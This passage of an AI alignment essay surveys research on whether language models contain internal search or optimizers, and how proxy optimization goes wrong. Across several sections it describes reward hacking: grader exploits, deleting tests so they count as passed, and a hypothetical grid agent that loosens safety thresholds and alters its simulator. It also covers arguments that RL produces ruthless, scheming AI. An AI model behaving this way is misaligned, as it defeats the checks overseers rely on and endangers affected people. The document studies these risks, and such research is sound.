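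A commenter thought this was too confident about what direct optimizers require. The commenter argued that feed-forward networks, in which information only moves forward through the layers, can represent a wide range of computations, and nobody has ruled out that some of these are direct optimizers. The commenter also said that language models imitate goal-directed people rather well, which suggests that a forward pass contains something close to search. Another participant answered that large-scale training might instead have produced heuristics that add up to goal-directed behaviour. A third observed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote better code when it wrote out a plan first, as if it were using the text to do some of the searching that it couldn't do internally.

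### Whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent inside

The disagreement about forward passes is hard to settle from behaviour alone, because a search and a good set of heuristics can produce the same output. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether anyone could define the terms so that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Such an architecture might consist of a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. John Wentworth later posed a version of the question and offered a bounty for progress on it, according to Dovetail's page on the *Agent structure problem*. If the implication held in a strong form, anyone who saw an AI steer reliably towards a goal in many settings could conclude that it contained a search.

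One reply to Garrabrant counted any system as agent-like if its actions make some consequence, specified in advance, more likely than it would be by chance. Bacteria meet this definition, although evolution produced their responses and they do not plan. Under a definition this broad, agent-like behaviour reveals little about what is happening inside a system.

Alex Altair described a possible theorem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. A policy here is anything that receives observations and returns actions. The idea is to run every policy in every environment in a varied collection, score the results and discard the policies that do badly. The environments need to be varied because a very simple rule can do well in a narrow collection. For example, keeping to the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops.

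Some of the remaining policies could still be giant lookup tables, with a row for each sequence of observations the policy might receive. If k different observations are possible at each step, there are

kᵀ

sequences of length T. With just two possible observations, that means 1,024 rows after ten steps and about 10³⁰ after a hundred. Every additional step doubles the number. Altair therefore proposes to limit the length of a policy's description as well, which excludes the full tables but leaves shorter programs that produce the same behaviour.

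Alfred Harwood points out in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) that a lookup table grows with the number of entries, even with the most efficient code for them. A program that computes the answers can stay the same size.

Altair hopes that the surviving policies will have more and more agent structure as the runs get longer, the required performance rises, and the permitted policy length falls. Ideally, one could calculate the least amount of agent structure a model must contain from its size, running time and performance. In 2024 this was not yet even a conjecture, because "agent structure" had no mathematical definition. Altair suspected that some version was true but said that a disproof would be just as exciting.

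A later paper, *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, treats policies as finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. It sets an upper limit on how robust a certain class of "unstructured" policies can be, and shows that all policies above that limit share a structural feature. This does infer structure from behaviour, but showing that policies share a feature is much weaker than showing that they contain a planner.

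The size argument doesn't rule out a large store of short circuits, because such a store is already a compressed version of the full table. The argument shows that a capable model must have some structure, but not whether that structure is a search or a well-organized set of heuristics.

Garrabrant was also willing to count agent-like architecture in a system's history, since the only practical way to fill a table with agent-like responses may be to have an agent search for them. If training did the searching for a language model, the claim that agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture is much easier to accept and much less alarming, because the finished model could be like Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap, a product of optimization that does no optimizing itself. A ruthless trick would then be evidence that some process had searched, but not that the search was still running.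 A model that found new extreme solutions in situations unlike its training would be better evidence of an ongoing search, provided its stored circuits could not produce those solutions by generalizing or combining.

### A search that calls on heuristics

Search and stored heuristics can also work together. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a trained network proposes promising moves and estimates how good a position is, and a tree search builds on those proposals. Wentworth and Thane Ruthenis, who write on AI alignment, have defended a mixed position in which a general-purpose search uses stored heuristics in a similar way.

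Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) presents a toy model of how training could create such a system. The agent begins with many shallow heuristics, each of which recommends an action in response to some part of the situation. Together they earn at least half of the possible reward, but the environment is too complicated for them to do well enough. Training then adds a general-purpose search, which takes a model of the world and a description of a desired state and returns the actions it predicts will bring the world closest to that state.

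Ruthenis thinks training is unlikely to simply point the search at whatever earns reward. The agent's model of the world may not include the source of the reward, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genes. The heuristics also contain useful knowledge stored as habits, which the search cannot access. Giving the search full control would discard that knowledge and lower the score, and training keeps only changes that raise it. So the heuristics would control the search at first. They could set its problems, bias it while it runs or override its results, much as fear can keep a person from even considering a plan.

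Ruthenis expects this arrangement to change. The agent could use its search to work out what each heuristic is for. If the search followed one heuristic after another, the agent would often undo its own work, and going through a long list of them would be slow. Training would therefore favour merging the many local aims into one objective, which would also guide the agent in unfamiliar situations. This would eventually turn the store of heuristics into a single optimizer.

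The model assumes that a general-purpose search appears, which the lookup-table account calls into question. It also includes no estimate of how much training the merger would take, so developers might finish training while the heuristics still determined the network's behavior. But if even the early stages are realistic, finding many short circuits in a network is not evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer of this kind would depend on them.

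### Turner's argument about evaluators

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that extreme solutions come from searches in which a fixed evaluator scores every plan and the agent's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score. As in regressional Goodhart, choosing the top score favours plans that the evaluator overrates, and the effect gets stronger as the agent considers more plans. If the range of plans is wide enough, it will include some that completely mislead the evaluator. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

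Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about how she would rate his plans. As he gets cleverer, he finds flaws in her judgement. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Eventually he discovers a meaningless pattern of scribbles that she would rate ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The other child cares about working hard. He may misjudge some of his plans, but he has no reason to look for ones that would fool anybody.

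In Turner's account, the second kind of mind has values that influence its decisions in particular contexts. A person who values candy has thousands of small tendencies to notice it, buy it or think about it, and none of them is a total score that the person tries to maximize. Such a mind can still plan. Turner sketches an agent that repeatedly generates five changes to its current plan and accepts the first one it predicts will improve the outcome. This kind of mind can also think about its own thinking, and avoid lines of thought it expects to end in self-deception.

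If Turner is right, an AI could search and pursue goals without the kind of maximization that drives edge instantiation. Turner attributes edge instantiation mostly to an extremely wide search whose only target is a fixed score. The distinction between a single optimizer and a store of circuits is then less sharp, since many contextual influences could direct a modest search without merging into one objective.

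Critics thought the problem could come back in another form. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds, and the AI's concept of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI may find what it considers a wonderful new way to make diamonds, while the programmer thinks it exploits an edge case. One commenter said the conflict between them is still there but "just off-stage". Another noted that choosing among two or three plans is not safe in itself, because something had to generate those plans. Yudkowsky's satisficer has the same weakness.

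Turner accepts that an extremely capable AI with the wrong values would still be dangerous, and that someone else could still feed misleading inputs to an AI with good values. Turner claims only that an agent need not use its own intelligence to find the errors in its evaluator.

### Byrnes's argument from reinforcement learning

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who focuses on brain-like algorithms, doubts that such a benign design would arise by default. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 post about artificial superintelligence, Byrnes asks how an AI manages to do anything impressive. Random actions would almost never found a successful company or create a new science, so some process must select the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who already know what to do, or it has desires about the future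 and searches for actions that fulfil them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.

On this view, language models have mostly relied on imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives a partly invented example of a model's chance of writing a correct answer to a difficult proof question. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after the model has learned to predict text, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On those figures, learning to predict text supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement. Byrnes argues that imitation brings human decency along with human skill, because nice behaviour in internet text seldom turns into ruthless betrayal when circumstances change.

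Reinforcement learning has no such source of decency. Its algorithms look for whatever raises a reward, and programmers have to write that reward as computer code. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, from July 2026, Byrnes retells the story of a student who used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The winning program played moves so far away that its opponent crashed. The problem remains when the evaluator is a trained network. When researchers searched for the images that an image classifier would score highest, they got bizarre pictures.

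The tic-tac-toe case shows that optimization can find a ruthless solution. It is less useful for telling where the optimizer is, because the evolutionary algorithm did the searching and the program it produced may not have searched at all. Byrnes's argument for search inside the AI depends more on developers wanting AIs that can carry out long, original projects, which he thinks require explicit goals and planning. If an AI lacked these, developers would treat that as a fault and keep working until they fixed it.

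Byrnes also replies to people who say that reinforcement learning does not produce perfect maximizers of reward. A ruthless agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences, want something other than the reward, or have many goals. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. Such an agent is ruthless because it does not care whether people live or die. Turner's picture of many contextual values is therefore reassuring only if some of those values are kind, and Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write a reward that would ensure this. This argument also means that Byrnes's conclusion does not require a single optimizer in the strict sense.

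For language models, the argument depends on how much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. Byrnes suggests that training with verifiable rewards may make models more competent but also more prone to scheming, although better training environments might improve this tradeoff. In July 2026, Byrnes still thought that language models chose their actions mainly by imitation and excluded them from the argument. A commenter on the February post had already objected that reinforcement learning made up a growing share of language model training, so evidence from earlier models might not hold for long.

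Byrnes expects superintelligence to need consequentialism whether or not it comes from language models. In a thought experiment from the February discussion, people seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science, the models would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. Byrnes claims that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that centuries of such selection would dilute the influence of human text.

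Arguing the optimists' side, the commenter replied that humans have made this kind of progress as consequentialists with social instincts, and that a model might learn to imitate both. Byrnes answered that models are good at imitating what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that carries over to an unfamiliar subject. The commenter personally thought that language models with more reinforcement learning and perhaps a better memory could probably make progress in the box, but expected that developers who built such models would probably make them ruthless by accident.

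## How much optimization selection and chaining supply

In the comments under *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, the author raised an objection to the post's argument. If each forward pass can add about 10 bits of optimization pressure to the text so far, a model made of shallow circuits could still build up many bits, reaching 1,000 after a hundred tokens. The author doubted that bits add up this way but left the question open.

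Picking a single circuit supplies far less optimization. A selector that always found the best of 100 million stored circuits would supply about 27 bits, and one that always found the best of a quadrillion would supply about 50. A shallow selector that matches surface features would supply much less than either. But even a few bits can ruin a goal if the proxy has the wrong kind of error.

### Choosing the best of many

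The simplest model writes the proxy as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an option and X is the error in measuring it. In best-of-n sampling, someone draws n options and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which is log₂ n bits of selection.

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow bell curves. For large n, the best proxy score is then roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, so it grows very slowly as n increases. The best of 1,024 options is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 million about 5.7, and the best of a quadrillion about 8.

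Part of that gain is real and part is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a formula for the real share:

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If value and error vary equally, half of the gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. This is regressional Goodhart, and under these assumptions it never becomes strong, because choosing from more options still increases true value.

On a bell curve, values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong post, points out that fewer than 1% of results at least 4 standard deviations above average reach 5. A very high total is therefore more likely to combine a fairly high value with a fairly high error than to come from an enormous error alone.

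### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes selection when value and error are independent, the error has a heavy tail, and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. It proves that as the required proxy score rises without limit, the expected true value returns to its ordinary average. Mild selection can help at first, but strong selection finds options with enormous errors and ordinary value. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

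In the heavy-tailed result, "catastrophic" means that all the benefit of optimization disappears, not that the goal ends up below its starting level. If value and error are independent, selecting for high proxy scores is never worse on average than choosing at random.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimization by keeping a model close to its starting point. They measure the distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original output distributions, usually in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

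For example, suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that raises this chance to 1 in 100 gains at least about 10 points of average reward and takes about 0.15 nats of optimization. If the policy instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the gain would be about the same but would take only 0.0003 nats. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 once in 100 outputs would require about 5,000 nats.

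Best-of-n sampling cannot exploit rare errors so cheaply, because it can only return something that turned up among the n draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives an upper limit on its reward for a family of distributions whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ). The limit grows in proportion to

(ln n)^(1/θ)

For a bell curve, θ is 2, and increasing n from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the limit by about 1.7. If θ is 1/2, which allows a heavy tail, the same increase multiplies the limit by 9. The paper concludes that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart under these conditions. The limit applies to the proxy, so it doesn't guarantee that the goal improves.

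Heavy tails may not explain the over-optimization seen in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also ran an adversarial search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it just 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats of KL divergence and barely raised the average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and future reward models may behave differently. Even with light-tailed errors, a reward model can be over-optimized if its errors depend on the true value.

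### When the worst options get the largest errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of such dependence. A model has three possible outputs, two reasonable ones and a hack that scores highest on the proxy. It produces the hack 2% of the time.

| Output | Chance | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
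| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, the proxy goes up with true quality, so a developer who checked a few samples might trust it. Random outputs have an average quality of 0.74. Taking the best of four by proxy score raises this to 0.84, because the good output usually scores higher than the mediocre one and the hack seldom appears. With more samples, the hack appears more often, and it gets the highest proxy score whenever it appears. With 19 or more samples, the average quality is lower than with no selection, and with 100 it is 0.47.

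So strong Goodharting can begin with just over 4 bits of selection, even without a heavy tail or a long chain. The selection can come from a person who keeps the top-scoring output, or from a selector inside the model that ranks candidate circuits by the same flawed proxy.

How a proxy's errors relate to true quality matters more than how large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which a proxy overrates everything by the same amount. The ranking is still perfect, so best-of-n sampling cannot systematically lower true quality. Between these extremes, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible outcomes as selection gets stronger. True quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

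Error can depend on the goal without causing a reversal. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a goal and an error that follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. Their formula implies that a proxy that rises with the goal at ordinary levels also rises with it at extreme levels here. A good proxy turns harmful only if the relationship between goal and error changes at the extremes, as in the three-output example.

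Majka and El-Mhamdi also worked out a case in which the goal falls to its minimum. The goal has an average of 1 and cannot go below 0, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly

(η / m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. If b is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. If b is 4, doubling the threshold cuts it to an eighth, so here a lighter tail makes the damage worse. This contrasts with the independent case, where lighter error tails are safer.

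### What experiments with reward models found

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how fast performance on a goal falls when a model optimizes a learned proxy. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used the "gold" score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those as proxies, and tracked the gold score as they optimized each proxy.

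Both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning first raised the gold score and then lowered it. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is about 16 bits of selection. They attributed part of the shortfall at every level to regressional Goodhart, and the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on.

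Larger proxies held up better under optimization. Enlarging the model that produced the answers from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make the decline start earlier, and both sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this experiment, the proxy had more influence than the size of the optimized model on where the decline began. The researchers did not expect these models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

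Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. Subtracting an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty from each score removed the fall, which suggests that much of the damage came from answers unlike those the scorer was trained on.

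Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given quantity of preference data can support. They model options as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence in nats and the proxy comes from M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of options relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, further optimization cannot raise this ceiling, because the data contain too little information about which options are best. If p is 1, then 300,000 comparisons support at most about 13 nats of useful optimization and a gain of about 5.2 standard deviations.

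To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward each proxy could produce. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), which explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

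These results suggest that optimizing a proxy helps only up to a point. They don't depend on what does the optimizing, so they also apply to chains.

### Adding up the steps of a chain

A task with twenty steps can illustrate how a chain compares with a single choice. Each step offers four options, whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score of the sequence is the sum of the scores of the twenty chosen options.

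Four options at each of 20 steps give 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Taking the best option at each step finds the highest-scoring sequence after comparing only 80 options. The bits add up in the sense that each step contributes exactly 2 of the 40 bits needed to find the best of 4²⁰ sequences.

But the result is less extreme than 40 bits suggests, because the trillion sequences are all built from the same 80 options. The best of four options is 1.03 above average, so twenty choices total 20.6 above average. A random sequence's total has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, which puts the chosen sequence 4.6 standard deviations above average. If every sequence had its own freshly drawn options, about one in 480,000 would do as well, which is equivalent to 19 bits. The best of a trillion independent sequences would be about 7.1 standard deviations above average.

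The KL divergence gives a figure close to 19 bits. For best-of-n sampling, it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats, or 0.92 bits when n is 4. Twenty steps come to about 18 bits. Both ways of counting are correct, but they compare the result with different defaults. The 40 bits compare it with a random pick from the options that happened to be available, while the 19 bits also take account of luck in which options were available.

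Even at 19 bits, choosing step by step is very efficient. Arranging the same 80 options into four complete sequences and keeping the best would gain only 4.6 points instead of 20.6, and matching the chain this way would take hundreds of thousands of complete sequences. The chain's total grows in proportion to its length, while the gain from choosing among complete sequences grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

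But a chain's length alone does not make the Goodharting strong. If half the variation in each score comes from true value and half from independent error, the chain gains 10.3 points of each. With a thousand steps, both gains would be fifty times larger, and true value would still be increasing.

The steps must also select for the same score. If only five of the twenty steps selected for the proxy and the rest used unrelated criteria, the proxy would gain 5.1 points, which is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 3 bits. If ten steps selected for the proxy and ten selected against it equally strongly, the average gain would be zero.

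This partly answers the question about 10 bits per token. Kwa and colleagues note that the KL divergence for a whole sequence of actions is the sum of the divergences at each action, so a chain's total departure from its default behaviour does add up across tokens. But a language model chooses most tokens partly for grammar, sense and style, and a change in its output can increase the KL divergence without raising the proxy. Only bits that select for the proxy count towards Goodharting, and they build up only if later steps keep selecting for it.

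A small allowance per step can therefore add up to a large one over a chain. A limit of 0.1 nats per step permits 100 nats over a thousand steps. Under the bell-curve formula, the largest possible gain rises from about 0.45 standard deviations of a single step's score to about 14 standard deviations of the total score.

### When a good ending needs a poor start

In the twenty-step illustration, choosing one option never affects the later ones. Suppose one opening option scores 3 points below average but unlocks a final option worth 30. Choosing that opening and then the best option at each later step would earn about 45.5 points. A chain that takes the best immediate score at every step will reject that opening and finish with 20.6. Selecting more carefully by immediate score would not help, because the chain already picks the highest one every time.

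The chain would find the better sequence if it looked far enough ahead, but a brute-force search would have to check 1,024 continuations to look five steps ahead and about 275 billion to look nineteen steps ahead. Backtracking takes far less computation in this case. A process could try each of the four openings, complete each sequence by taking the best option at every step, and compare the four totals, scoring about 300 options in all. This shortcut works because only the opening changes what is available later. If every choice changed all the later options, the process might have to examine most of the trillion sequences.

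Many of the extreme plans in thought experiments begin with steps that make no immediate progress. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent would have to build its helpers before they could carry any water. A chain of short circuits that each respond to immediate progress would be unlikely to begin such a plan. It could more easily reach a bad result through steps that each improve the proxy a little, such as making an answer longer and longer for a grader that rewards length.

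A chain can look ahead without searching while the model is running if each option's score includes an accurate estimate of where that option leads. It can then take the poor opening just by choosing the highest score. AlphaGo's trained network makes such estimates. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model the opening directly if the model sometimes plays it by chance and then earns a high final reward, unless developers use a method that keeps later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps.

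This narrows what the single-optimizer account needs to explain. Search is most valuable for finding a sequence that is new, depends on interactions between distant steps, and has no reliable signs of progress along the way.

### Errors that repeat along a chain

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* describes chain of thought as combining calls to related circuits. How closely their errors are related makes a large difference. If a chain has N steps, each with an error of standard deviation 1, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total error is

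√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

For a hundred steps, this is 10 if the errors are uncorrelated, because most of them cancel out, and 100 if they are identical. A correlation of only 0.1 gives 33. Longer chains widen the gap. With a thousand steps, the total is 32 for uncorrelated errors and 318 for a correlation of 0.1.

By themselves, correlated errors only make the total less predictable, and they are as likely to lower it as to raise it. They become a problem for the goal when someone selects for high totals. In this illustration, a person runs 1,024 chains of a hundred steps each and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The steps' true values are independent and also have a standard deviation of 1, and everything is normally distributed.

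| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of total error | Gain in proxy | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 46 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 112 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 327 | 3 |

Every row uses 10 bits of selection. As the errors become more alike, the winning chain's apparent value rises while its true value falls. The real share of the improvement drops from half with uncorrelated errors to about 1% with identical errors. Even then, selection still improves the goal slightly, so shared errors of this kind waste optimization without making it harmful. They would cause strong Goodharting if the largest shared errors also coincided with low true value, as they do for the hack in the three-output example.

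Shared errors are hard to average away. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* observed that enough independent evaluations could smooth out even heavy-tailed errors, but that separate human raters are not independent enough because they tend to make the same mistakes. A language model's successive passes are probably even less independent, since every pass uses the same weights and reads much of the same text. If the model wrongly treats a confident tone as a sign of correctness, that error can affect a hundred steps in the same way.

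Replacing the proxy along the way can help, because a new proxy may not have the old one's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the effect for reinforcement learning in which developers train a fresh reward model for each of k rounds. If the constants stay the same and the rounds' distances (the square roots of their KL divergences) simply add, the final gold score is higher than in one long round by

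βd log k

where d is now the total distance. The benefit comes from reducing the decline that the paper attributes mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional errors are unaffected, and if each new reward model repeated the old one's mistakes, the assumption of constant β would be too optimistic.

Heavy-tailed errors affect chains differently because a single step can decide the total. Suppose one option in 10,000 has an error large enough to outweigh everything else in the chain. A single choice among four options will include such an option about once in 2,500 times. A chain of a hundred such choices has about a 4% chance of including one, and a chain of a thousand has about a 33% chance. A process that favours the highest score will take that option whenever it appears. The chain's length matters here because each added step is another opportunity for the proxy to fail in this way.

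### How a chain could combine these properties

A chain of short circuits can have a shared score, shared errors, heavy tails and lookahead all at once. At every step, a model working on a program might have in its context the instruction to pass the tests, which would give the steps a common score. The steps would share errors because the same network computes them all. The heavy tail could come from deleting the tests, a rare option that would have an enormous error if the grader counted missing tests as passed. The model could look ahead by writing out several plans and comparing them, or by trying one, seeing the result and going back.

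Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculated how much information about human preferences a proxy would need to remain safe under very strong optimization. They consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. The proxy must then contain at least

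D / p

bits of information about the true goal. Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. D measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of maximizing an objective unrelated to the true one. As an illustration, if D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid has to reduce outages and pass simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then modifies the simulator, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

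The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is far too pessimistic for most real goals. The authors prove a similar limit for outcomes that fall into groups with equal values, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work. They also prove that, under mild conditions, moderately optimizing some proxy with very little information improves on the starting point, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

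A chain that always takes the best immediate score may stay in this moderate range because it misses plans that begin badly. Lookahead removes that protection, and it turns the chain into a single optimizer if the chain compares whole plans by one shared score. A chain without a single optimizer can still Goodhart strongly if its steps share errors and keep favouring the same flaw, or if the errors are heavy-tailed and one step finds a large enough one.

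## What one pass can compute and what a chain of thought adds

Looking ahead or backtracking takes a series of steps that each depend on the one before. Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers in pairs, for example, takes seven additions but has a serial depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. The serial depth of a forward pass limits how much searching a language model can do before it writes a token.

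### Counting the steps in GPT-3

The lookup-table post roughly estimated how many sequential steps one pass takes in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Most of a layer's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each output is a sum of 12,288 products. The network can compute all the products at once, but adding them in pairs takes 13 to 14 rounds, since 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A layer runs five multiplications and a softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights) in a row. At 13 to 14 rounds each, that makes 78 to 84 steps per layer, or about 7,500 to 8,100 for the whole pass.

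More careful methods give a similar figure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width, S the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For GPT-3 reading 2,048 tokens, this comes to 8,064. Doubling the width would add only 384 steps, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

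Newer models are not much deeper. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits of 4,490 to 11,662 steps for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available chain-of-thought model above 17,000 steps. Counting larger operations as single steps gives much smaller numbers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 post, cites an estimate of about 400 serial operations for GPT-3, presumably because a whole matrix multiplication counts as one.

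### What a few thousand steps allow

A pass with 8,000 steps cannot carry out a procedure that needs 10,000 steps in sequence, unless some shallower procedure gives the same answer. The practical limit is tighter, because most of the 8,000 steps only add up numbers. GPT-3 has 96 rounds of attention, so in one pass it can make at most 96 lookups in its text in sequence, with each lookup depending on the result of the one before. Models may not use all of that depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that layers in the second half of the models studied contributed much less than those in the first half.

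A network with low depth can still compare many options. If it has scores for a million options, it can find the highest in only 20 rounds by comparing them in pairs and keeping the higher of each pair. But it has too few layers to work out a score that depends on a long series of events, unless it learned a quick estimate during training or examines many continuations in parallel, which soon uses up its width.

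A few layers can still coordinate a lot of parallel work. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), a transformer with R + 1 layers can imitate R rounds of work by many machines that exchange messages after each round. The width must grow with the input, and the original proof assumed infinitely precise numbers.

This weakens the lookup-table post's inference that a shallow selector would only match surface features. Such a selector couldn't simulate each circuit's consequences step by step, but it could still rank all the circuits by one standard, a learned estimate of their reward.

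The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the post on Astra, asked several specialists in circuit complexity about limits on depth and reported that a limit has to be very low to rule out much. He called a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". The post's author takes this to mean hundreds of layers, and GPT-3, with 96, is not far below that.

A 1987 result gives better grounds for doubting that one pass can do much planning. It concerns Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning in which an agent chooses actions with partly random results and tries to maximize its total reward. If widely believed conjectures are true, no low-depth circuit of reasonable size can solve such planning problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from this that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. Particular planning problems may still have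 shortcuts that a network can learn.

### What the complexity theorems say

Theorists usually study what happens as inputs get longer while the number of layers in a transformer stays fixed. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that such transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a reasonable number of gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs and compute, for instance, whether most of them are on. Counting and multiplication are in TC⁰, but most theorists believe that many problems with long chains of dependent steps are outside it.

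A long enough chain of thought removes the restriction. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how what a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it may write before answering an input of length n.

| Length of the chain of thought | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
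| Proportional to n | At least every problem an ordinary algorithm solves in time proportional to n |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time |

For an input of a million tokens, a logarithmic chain would be a small multiple of 20 tokens. A chain that short should not be able to decide, for example, whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

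The proof for longer chains also shows how a series of simple passes can carry out any algorithm. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token records the symbol the machine has just written and the direction it moved. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the network adds up the recorded moves to work out that position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

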